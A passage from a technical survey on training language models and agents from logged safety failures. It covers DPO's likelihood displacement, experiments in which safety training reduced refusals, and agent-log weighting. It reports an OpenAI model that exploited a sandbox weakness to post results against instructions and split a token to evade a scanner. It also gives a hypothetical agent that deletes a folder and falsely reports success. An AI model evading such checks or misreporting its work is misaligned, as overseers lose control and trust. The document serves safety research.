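3. Rearrange the definition to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β · ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x).
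4. Assume the Bradley–Terry model, so that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ as in KTO's loss. Both responses share the same prompt, so β · ln Z(x) cancels.
5. Replace π* with the model being trained, and make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The loss for each pair is therefore

−ln σ( β · ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

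The trainer can compute all four probabilities by teacher forcing, so the loss needs no new text.

The cancellation in step 4 makes the method practical, but it also means that the loss constrains only the difference between the two responses, as explained in the section on coverage. In the toy prompt, with S as the winner, H1 as the loser and β = 0.1, the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If training leaves S at 0.50 and makes H1 fifty times less likely, the loss falls to 0.52. It falls to the same value if S halves to 0.25 and H1 becomes a hundred times less likely. In the second case, B and H2 together hold 75% of the probability instead of 50%, and the loss is the same however they divide it. Because the loss allows the probability of the safe response to fall, it matters whether this happens in practice.

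### How a preferred response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. This can't happen in the toy model, where each response has its own adjustable score. There, DPO raises S's score and lowers H1's by the same amount, so S always becomes more likely.

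A real language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own vector matches h. Changing h therefore changes the score of every token. To widen the gap between a preferred token and a rejected one, training moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

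In a made-up example, each word's vector has two features, the first for how affirmative the word is and the second for how plain it is. The model is trained to choose "No" over "Never". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−2, 1) − (−3, −1) = (1, 2). Suppose h moves by half this difference.

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
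| No | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | (−3, −1) | −2.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The probability of "Never" falls almost to zero, as intended. But "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the difference between them contains little of that shared meaning. The remaining difference, "plainer and slightly less negative", describes "Yes" better than it describes "No". Training also adjusts each word's own vector, which pushes "No" up, so "No" loses probability only when the shared effect is stronger than this push.

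Razin and colleagues tested this on real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to a single prompt for 100 steps. They repeated this with up to ten prompts and dropped runs with unstable training. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose most in all eight stable runs.

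The rise in the probability of "Yes" didn't last. By step 25, other spellings of "no", such as the lower-case word after a space, had the largest increases in probability. In Gemma-2B, words meaning "yes" were among those with the largest increases in only a few of the ten runs. The effect also depended on the pair. Training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" as well, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". The experiment shows that training on one harmless-looking pair can push a model towards the opposite answer, though the shift may be brief.

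### The refusal experiment

The same mechanism did lasting damage in a test of safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. They used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and set aside 15% for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

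One pass of DPO made both models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before training, Llama wrote two short refusals with nearly the same wording. Afterward, it wrote the email.

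The response pairs caused the drop in refusal rates. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Razin and colleagues found that training only on these pairs, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates as training on the full set had.

Razin and colleagues trained the models fairly aggressively, using the largest learning rate that remained stable, 50 times the rate in the one-word tests. They also point out that many developers have used DPO successfully, and they don't claim that it usually backfires. Still, a drop of 41 percentage points is striking because the models were training only to refuse, with no competing goal of being helpful.

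Pairing each logged failure with a safe response makes this problem less likely than it was with these pairs, because one of the two responses is always a failure. The risk rises again if a developer adds pairs of acceptable responses ranked by politeness or style.

### A score for finding harmful pairs

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their theory. It uses the hidden vectors that the model computes while reading each response. Let H_w be the sum of those vectors over the tokens of the winner, and H_l the same sum for the loser. The *centred hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, score is

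H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. Computing the score takes one teacher-forced pass over the log and doesn't generate any new text.

They tested the score on two general preference datasets by training on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. On one, UltraFeedback, training on groups with higher scores always reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on groups with low scores increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect, so comparing the texts alone is a poor substitute for the score.

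The raw score depends on response length, which matters for safety logs because refusals are often short and harmful answers long. Suppose the average vector of a 20-token refusal has a norm of 1, and its dot product with the average vector of a harmful answer is 0.5. If the harmful answer also has 20 tokens, the score is 200 − 400 = −200. If it has 400 tokens, the score is 4,000 − 400 = 3,600, although the content is no more similar. Razin and colleagues therefore used average vectors instead of sums in the safety experiment, which would give 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in both cases.

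They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and compared the result with two other remedies. One added an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred response to the loss. The other used different data, in which each pair contained a refusal and a human-labelled non-refusal, both written by a varied set of models. The table shows how much the log-probability of the preferred responses changed.

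| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| With fine-tuning on the winner | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on labelled pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with fine-tuning on the winner |

Filtering did not stop likelihood displacement. The preferred responses still became much less likely, but the probability must have gone mostly to other refusals. Tracking the probability of the preferred responses therefore isn't enough to tell whether training is going well, because the filtered run looks nearly as bad as the original on that measure.

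The filter left about 18 pairs. At the stated batch size of 32, one pass through them gives a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. Fewer updates could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. When Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the pairs, the refusal rate dropped again. The comparison with other models' pairs is also confounded, because it used a fifth of the learning rate.

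A light human edit may be risky for the same reason as a pair of refusals. If a person changes one dangerous step halfway through a long answer, the text before that step is identical in both responses. Its probability cancels out of the loss, so the loss does not keep that probability from falling. The two responses also have almost the same hidden vectors, which gives a score near zero, well above the −0.5 in the example. Razin and colleagues did not test edited responses, so this follows only from their theory.

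### What later work confirms and disputes

Other researchers broadly agree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several groups that blame pairs of similar responses, though they measured similarity differently. It also cites evidence that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Only a few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so when a correct answer loses probability, a wrong one is likely to gain it.

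Researchers agree less about whether to discard similar pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings. DPO worked worse as the gap narrowed, but the narrow-gap pairs were still useful for ordinary fine-tuning on the higher-rated response. Their method first trains with DPO on the wide-gap pairs, then fine-tunes on the higher-rated responses from the rest. It beat plain DPO on three chat benchmarks.

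This is consistent with the safety result. When both answers in a pair on a general topic are good, the displaced probability often goes to a third good answer, so filtering removes information and prevents little harm. Quality ratings also measure something different from hidden vectors, since two responses that differ in one dangerous step can have very different ratings but almost the same hidden vectors.

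Adding a term that fine-tunes the model on the preferred response has worked well. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found that it largely prevented the probability of preferred responses from falling, but did not test training without it. Researchers have also proposed many replacements for DPO's loss. The same paper cites a comparison by Li (2026) of 20 variants, none of which outperformed the original after Li corrected for the number of comparisons. This suggests that choosing better pairs is more promising than changing the loss.

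Any selection method also needs a test for excessive refusal. Razin and colleagues measured only how often the models refused unsafe prompts, and a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on that measure. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which describes another way to select safety pairs, notes the same limitation in its own results and checks its models on 250 harmless prompts.

### Whether it matters who wrote the responses

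Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that pairing a stronger model's answers with the trained model's own gave some of the worst results in safety training, even though asking a better model for a safe answer is the obvious way to repair a failure. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, changing only the source of the pairs. They tried 100 harmful requests on each model and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded, averaged across the six models.

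| Winner | Loser | How the winner was chosen | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | Reward model | 14% |
| Any of 11 models | Any of 11 models | Reward model | 22% |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | People | 26% |
| Any of six similar models | Any of six similar models | Reward model | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | By source | 54% |
| Larger open model | Model's own | By source | 55% |
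| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Model's own | By source | 57% |

The bottom three rows change the quality of the labels as well as the source of the responses. Choosing by source means the model's own response is always rejected, even if it was a good refusal. With real recorded failures, the rejected response is known to be harmful, so those three rows may overstate the danger of borrowing safe answers.

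A fairer comparison is between the rows that used the same reward model. The model's own responses still do better than the 11-model pool, 14% to 22%. But on three of the six models the gap was only 2 or 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 requests. Response quality still differs even in this comparison, because a pool of 11 models provides better winners and worse losers than a single model.

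Wang and colleagues think that models learn to recognise who wrote a response instead of whether it is harmful. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the training loss on those pairs dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. A change of style alone can lower DPO's loss this much. Suppose it makes each token of a 200-token preferred response 8% more likely and each token of a 200-token rejected response 8% less likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.04, and the updates shrink by more than 90%. Training has then almost stopped, although the model may have learned nothing about safety.

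The researchers couldn't identify the cue. On one model, 51% of attacks succeeded after training on human-preferred responses. The rate was 49% after matching the length of the two responses in each pair, 60% after cleaning up their formatting, and 53% after matching their relevance.

The refusal experiment seems to contradict this, since pairs from other models did no harm there. In that test, both the winner and the loser came from a varied set of models, so the source was probably a weaker clue to which response should win. A refusal template, by contrast, has wording that identifies the winner every time.

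### Old pairs early, new pairs later

Sun and colleagues studied how the best source of training pairs changes during training. They trained three models in two rounds of DPO, using either pairs from an existing dataset written by other models (off-policy) or pairs that the current model had just written (on-policy). The prompts were the same for both sources, and one preference model labelled all the pairs, so the labelling rule was also the same. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on a chat benchmark.

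| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

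Llama, already a polished chatbot, learned more from its own responses in both rounds. Phi-2, the weakest model, learned more from other models' responses in both rounds. Zephyr gained most from old pairs in the first round and from its own pairs in the second. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, while a stronger one needs good examples close to what it already writes.

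The old pairs were more varied than the new ones and differed in quality, so Sun and colleagues ran another test to separate these differences from the effect of the pairs' source. They trained Zephyr on off-policy pairs written by Llama, which were better and less varied than the dataset's. In the first round, Llama's pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, Zephyr's own pairs by 5.6 and the dataset by 12.7. In the second round, after training on the dataset, Llama's pairs raised it by 8.6 points, Zephyr's own by 12.5 and the dataset by only 3.0. Much of the apparent effect of source therefore comes from variety and quality.

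On-policy pairs don't have to be regenerated at every training step. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) had each model write 64 responses per prompt before training and scored them with a reward model. The winner in each pair was the highest-scoring response, and the loser scored about two standard deviations below the average. Using responses from other sources reduced the benefit, but generating new ones during training did not improve on the fixed set. A developer whose log holds many responses from the current model might get the same benefit without new sampling.

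Both studies measured general ability, which may not predict safety well. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of sources had large effects on safety but almost no effect on performance on general tasks.

### Lost reasoning after safety training

Safety training often makes a model worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the *safety tax*. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, attribute part of it to imitating fixed responses. Their method, OPSA, trains on the model's own responses instead of on pairs. The model writes a response, and a frozen copy with an added safety instruction computes next-token probabilities for the same text. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's at every position.

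The table compares OPSA with two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning on prompts from the same dataset, averaging the results for five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One kind imitated responses from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the other imitated safe responses that the model being trained had written in advance.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
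|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| Imitating the larger model | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| Imitating its own stored responses | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

Imitating stored responses lowered reasoning scores by 3.5 points, even though the model had written them, while OPSA lowered scores by less than half a point. The gap of 3 points can't all be attributed to off-policy data, because the methods also differ in what they teach at each position. Imitation teaches one chosen token, while OPSA supplies the copy's probabilities for every possible token. The two kinds of imitation may also differ in the quality of their responses, because a much larger model wrote one set, and the trained model wrote the other with an added instruction to refuse harmful requests.

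*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found weaknesses in this kind of training. The instructed copy could steer a response back to safety less often when the model had already written more unsafe text. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference between the model and the copy, and 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety. Shortening the responses and training on only about 2% of the tokens improved both safety and reasoning over the full method. Some of the damage that Fu and colleagues blame on off-policy data may therefore come from training on irrelevant tokens.

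OPSA breaks the constraint on new unsafe outputs because the model answers dangerous prompts throughout training. But the copy's probabilities come from teacher forcing, so a developer could apply the same correction to the opening tokens of stored failures. Neither group tested this, but it would probably work best with failures from the current model.

### Conditions for a useful pair

These results suggest some practical rules for turning a failure into a pair.

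- The winner should be safe in itself. DPO rewards whatever separates the winner from the loser, so a slightly less dangerous set of instructions would count as a success.
- One response should be safe and the other a real failure. Pairs of two refusals, and pairs of two non-refusals, both lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment.
- The responses should differ in more than a few words. If the safe version is a light edit, ordinary fine-tuning on it avoids the risk of displacement, and Pang and colleagues found that such fine-tuning can still extract value from pairs that are hard to tell apart.
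- Style shouldn't reveal the winner. Accepted responses from the model that failed are the best source, given Wang and colleagues' results. If the safe answers have to come from another model, adding some of that model's failures as losers should make the source a weaker clue.
- The failure should be one that the current model might still produce. Old pairs added little for Llama, which was already a good chatbot, and teacher forcing can show which failures have become very unlikely.
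- The dataset should also include harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the winner and a needless refusal as the loser. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the two methods that reduced harmful answers most also raised refusals of harmless prompts from under 1% to between 7% and 10%.

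## Records of agents that act over many steps

An agent repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result before choosing its next action. A record of an agent is a whole *run*, which contains the user's request, then each action and its tool result. Here a_t is the action at step t, and x_t is everything the agent could see when it chose that action. Each step looks like an ordinary record, with x_t as the prompt and a_t as the response, except that each action helps determine the next prompt. Teacher forcing gives the probability of each recorded action without executing anything.

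### Where the stored results stop applying

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate photos from a folder, and the run goes like this:

1. The agent lists the folder.
2. It compares the files and finds 12 duplicates.
3. It deletes the whole folder.
4. It empties the bin.
5. It reports that it has removed the duplicates.

A better agent would move only the 12 duplicates to the bin at step 3. The log doesn't include what the computer would have returned after that action, and the later results come from a computer where the folder no longer exists. An agent log therefore lacks both a label for the new model's action and everything that would have followed it, while a log of single responses lacks only the label for the new model's answer.

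In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly stored results go out of date by repeating a coding agent's stored actions in a fresh copy of the environment up to a chosen step, then letting a different model take over. When the switch came 30% of the way through a run, the new model's first action differed from the stored one in about three-quarters of cases. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining stored steps still matched a situation that the new model reached, compared with 34% to 39% when the switch came 70% of the way through.

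A retrained version of the same model would probably follow the recorded steps for longer, but even an unchanged model may depart from them. When one of Gonuguntla's two models continued its own early runs, only 27% of the remaining steps matched the record, apparently because its low-precision serving software gave varying outputs. The other model matched 74%.

Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's own stored run on the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. There were very few such cases because these small agents rarely solved anything, but the stored runs clearly did not help.

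### How the ratios multiply

The probability that a policy π produces a particular run is

p(x) · Π_t π(a_t|x_t) · P(o_t|x_t, a_t),

where P(o_t|x_t, a_t) is the probability that the tool returns result o_t. Replacing the old policy μ with π changes only the action probabilities. When we divide one run probability by the other, the tools' probabilities cancel, which leaves

w = Π_t ρ_t, with ρ_t = π(a_t|x_t)/μ(a_t|x_t).

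The developer doesn't need to know how the tools work, as long as they haven't changed. But a run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, and this product quickly becomes extreme. Over 50 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.005.

For example, suppose that at every step the old agent takes a careful action with probability 0.85 and the new one with probability 0.935, a ratio of 1.1. The old agent takes a careful action at all 50 steps about once in 3,400 runs, and the new one about once in 29. A log of 1,000 runs from the old agent has a 26% chance of containing at least one fully careful run, and its expected effective sample size is about 6% of the runs.

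Real ratios are usually further from 1, because each action contains many tokens. For a 200-token action, a ratio of 1.1 means an average change of only about 0.05% per token. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that the weights of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four agent benchmarks. They measured this for an agent that chose half of its actions at random, so the policies they compared were quite different.

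Liu and colleagues then used standard estimators to rank versions of an agent that took different shares of random actions. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 means a reversed one. Averaged over six comparisons, inverse propensity weighting scored −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15, even though both used the old model's actual token probabilities. Self-normalised weighting scored +0.48, but the researchers attribute its positive results to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

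The paper's own method scored +0.82. It learns a simulator of the tools from stored runs and lets the new agent act inside that simulator, so the agent writes new text but calls no real tools. These averages are rough because most of the comparisons involved only five versions of an agent.

### Shortening the product

*Per-decision weighting* drops the ratios that come after a reward. If r_t is the reward at step t, the estimate is

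V = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t (Π_{k≤t} ρ_k) · r_t.

The estimate is still correct on average, because a later action can't change an earlier reward. With a ratio of 1.1 at every step, the deletion at step 3 gets a weight of 1.33 instead of the whole run's 117. The method needs labels on individual steps, and it doesn't reduce the weight when the harm comes at the end. Gonuguntla calls it a standard correction for agent logs but leaves testing it to later work.

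*State-frequency weighting* compares how often each policy reaches a given situation, regardless of the route or number of steps. If the old agent reaches a shop's payment page in 20% of runs and the new one in 30%, every record from that page gets a weight of 1.5 times the ratio for the action taken there. According to Rawat, the error of such an estimator can grow polynomially with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

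The condition is that what happens next depends only on the current situation. A language model's next action depends on its whole transcript, and long transcripts rarely repeat. Treating the entire transcript as the situation would satisfy the condition, but *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that the limit on precision would then be unchanged. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) adds that even knowing the frequencies exactly doesn't guarantee a lower variance.

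A training method for language-model agents ran into the same obstacle. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, replaced DPO's usual constraint with one on state frequencies. Because their states are transcripts, each frequency ratio turns back into a product of step ratios. The result is a version of DPO for whole runs that multiplies the log-ratio at step t, counting from zero, by

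γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T),

where T is the number of steps and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps, the last action gets 6% of the first one's weight. In eight of ten comparisons this beat ordinary DPO, by 0.005 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues think it helped because the late steps of their losing runs, which they generated for the purpose, were often meaningless repetition. In a safety log, where the harmful action may well come last, these weights could point training at the wrong steps.

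Ozolcer and Bae's health-coaching study avoids multiplying ratios across turns because it evaluates only each turn's choice of tool and style, not long-run value. They left the model that writes the replies unchanged, so a turn's weight is the tool ratio times the style ratio.

Always using a tool had an estimated average reward of 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. The estimate assumes that the conversation before each turn went as it did under the old coach. Users' ratings fell from 4.36 out of 5 in the first five turns to 4.12 after many turns, and the estimate can't show whether constant tool use would have slowed or hastened that decline. Evaluating whole conversations would not have been feasible with 23 sessions. If the old coach used a tool in half its turns, only about one 15-turn conversation in 33,000 would have used one in every turn.

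### Learning values from stored runs

Another approach learns a value Q(x_t, a_t), the total future reward to expect after taking action a_t. The trainer fits it to

r_t + γ · V(x_{t+1}),

where V is the expected value of the next situation and γ discounts later rewards. Repeating this passes a late penalty back one step at a time, so an early action can get a low value because of what it led to. There are no ratios to multiply. The cost is bias, since an error in a later value also passes back.

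Like predicted rewards, learned values can be far too high for actions missing from the log, so the trainer again needs some pessimism. *Conservative Q-learning*, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes, adds a penalty. In its basic form, this is

α · (E_{a∼ν}[Q(x_t, a)] − E_{a∼log}[Q(x_t, a)]),

where ν is a broad distribution over actions and α sets the strength. Minimising it lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of recorded ones. If the "actions" are single tokens, the trainer can compute the penalty over the whole vocabulary without generating text.

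*Implicit language Q-learning* was designed for language models and learns only from stored actions. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the method fits V, the estimated value of a state, with an asymmetric loss. The loss can penalise V more for falling below Q, the estimated value of a recorded action, than for exceeding it, which moves V towards the values of the better recorded actions. The final policy favours actions whose Q is above V.

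The clearest success with a realistic agent is *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trained a phone-control agent on 1,296 stored runs of web-shopping tasks. *Digi-Q* first learned the values of actions, then sampled 16 candidate actions for each stored screen and trained the agent to imitate the best one if its value was above average. The candidates came from a model that imitated the log, which kept them close to recorded behaviour without an explicit penalty. The new agent completed 58.0% of test tasks, compared with 25.0% for the agent that had made the log and 43.8% for one trained to imitate only successful runs. An earlier method that also practised on live devices reached 57.3%.

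Bai and colleagues measured task success rather than harm. Their method also samples new actions, which violates the strict constraint. This hardly matters when the actions are clicks, but it could matter when they are emails or programs.

A log can also make dangerous runs look safe when a monitor stops every run just before the harm. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, studied this problem with simulated robots. A robot moving too fast to stop before a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it soon will. Their value function estimates the worst violation still to come if the robot takes the best available actions, so it can flag the state in which a crash becomes unavoidable. Since the log has few or no crashes, they have a language model write a cautious rule for what counts as dangerous, and they generate bad continuations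 in a learned simulator. Software agents can reach similar states, such as having scheduled a deletion for midnight with no way to cancel it, but Xue and colleagues didn't test software agents.

### Finding the step to blame

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines the critical error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the rest of the run then went well. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proves that every failed run has exactly one first fatal step, after which no sequence of actions can succeed. The proof assumes predictable tools, a limited number of steps and a task that was possible at the start.

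The step that caused a failure can be hard to find. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from many points in failed runs and measured how often they then succeeded. They scored each step's contribution to the failure by how much the chance of success fell from before the step to after it. They also asked four judge models to name the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. At 66% of the steps the judges named, the measured chance of success didn't fall. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

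With as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, a small fall in the success rate could easily go unnoticed, so the 66% figure may overstate the judges' errors. Still, restarting at the measured point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labeled lowered it. The measurements took 15,576 new continuations, about 331 per failed run. A developer who can't rerun the agent has to work with labels like the judges'.

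Harm is often easier to locate than the cause of a failed task, because the log records the harmful action itself. For example, if an agent wrongly deletes a folder at step 3, that step is wrong whatever the agent does next. Harm is harder to locate when it comes from a combination of steps.

### Three ways to train on the photo run

| Training | What it teaches | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the whole run | All five actions become less likely | The agent may stop listing and comparing files, which was correct |
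| Penalise step 3 | Deleting the folder becomes less likely at that point | The agent may empty the folder with a different command |
| Train a safe action at step 3 | Moving the 12 duplicates becomes more likely than deleting the folder | The agent learns nothing about what to do afterwards |

How much the first method penalizes correct steps depends on the other runs in the log. Suppose 100 runs begin by listing the folder, and 80 end well (reward +1) and 20 end badly (−1). After subtracting the average reward of 0.6, each success pushes the probability of listing the folder up with weight 0.4, and each failure pushes it down with weight 1.6. Both totals are 32, so they cancel. If the archive contains only the 20 failures, a plain penalty pushes the probability down 20 times, with no successful runs to offset it.

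*PEARL* (2026) deals with this by checking whether an action pattern from failed runs also appears in successful ones before penalising it more strongly. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each action its own weight and trains a tool-using agent offline on one unfiltered batch of runs, which the agent collected beforehand by exploring the real environment. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) trains simulated robots using safe or unsafe labels on segments longer than a step but shorter than a run, with a loss similar to KTO's.

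Training the agent to take a safe action at step 3 makes the best use of a fixed log. The method is DPO, with the stored prefix x_3 as the prompt, the safe action as the preferred response and the deletion as the rejected one. The results of steps 1 and 2 are still valid, and the loss doesn't need a result for the safe action because nobody executes it. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou et al., 2026) used this kind of loss to make search agents safer, but it generated new attack runs and safe actions for training. It also trained on later risky steps and on the final answer. Training on later steps would matter in the photo run, because correcting step 3 alone would not teach the agent that the false report at step 5 was wrong.

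A person can write the safe action, or the log may already contain it. *RMSWeb* (2026) compares runs of the same web task, looks for matching situations where the agents acted differently, and keeps the successful run's decision. This produced about 4,500 training examples. A developer could match old runs in the same way, although one better outcome doesn't prove that the different action caused it.

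The log has no example of how to continue after the safe action. *MiRL* (2026) has a teacher model correct each mistake from the same prefix, then executes the correction to reveal later mistakes. This teaches recovery over several steps, but it requires running the agent again.

The trainer also has to choose where to cut the run. If the cut comes after the real mistake, the prefix contains that mistake, and training the model to imitate the prefix will teach it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, were more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards, mainly because the models could now copy its text. If an agent tried a forbidden command three times, it therefore seems sensible to train the model to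 take a safe action before the first attempt and again after each failure.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company used failures from real runs. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked.

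In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI warns that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. A labeller who judged one action at a time could miss the failure, and a penalty on the final step alone would not apply to the steps that prepared for it.

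OpenAI paused access, made several changes and then restored limited access.

| Change | What the recorded failures supplied | What required new runs |
|---|---|---|
| New evaluations | The kinds of situation to test | Running the model in them |
| Training the model to remember instructions for longer | OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained on the failures themselves | Checking that the model stayed aligned over longer runs |
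| A monitor that reads the whole run | Environments in which the model had misbehaved | Letting the model act in them again with the monitor on |

OpenAI calls the last test a replay, but the model generated new actions each time. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model wouldn't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill, but it timed out. OpenAI used the recorded failures to find what needed fixing, but had to let the model misbehave again to test the fixes.

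## Checking the trained model

Training on recorded failures can reach a low loss without making the model safer, so a developer needs other evidence before releasing the model. The first checks use teacher forcing, which computes the new model's probability for any stored response without generating text. These responses include *held-out* records, which the developer set aside before training.

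### What teacher forcing can show

For each held-out record, the developer computes the change in log-probability,

Δ = ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x),

where π_ref is the model before training. Four kinds of record are useful.

| Held-out records | Good result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | Much less likely | Little change, although failures used in training became very unlikely |
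| Safe responses to the same prompts | At least as likely as before | Less likely, along with the failures |
| Good answers to harmless prompts | Little change | Less likely |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | Little change | More likely |

If failures used in training become a million times less likely but the probability of held-out failures only halves, the model has mostly memorised which texts to avoid.

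A slight change in style can make a long failure several times less likely, because the probability ratios of its tokens multiply. It therefore helps to check which tokens became less likely. A sharp drop at the opening words, where the model commits to answering, or at the dangerous detail is better evidence that the training worked than a small drop at every token.

The developer can also estimate how often the model refuses without sampling any responses. Short openings such as "I can't help with" are probable enough that their summed probabilities give a useful estimate. Suppose 50 such openings, none of which is the start of another, have a total probability of 40% on held-out harmful prompts before training and 92% afterwards. On harmless prompts, the total rises from 1% to 9%. The trained model begins a refusal far more often on harmful prompts, but also nine times as often on harmless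 ones. The same calculation works partway through a response. After the developer feeds in the first 50 tokens of a held-out failure, the next-token probabilities give a clue to whether the model would stop and refuse or continue the failure.

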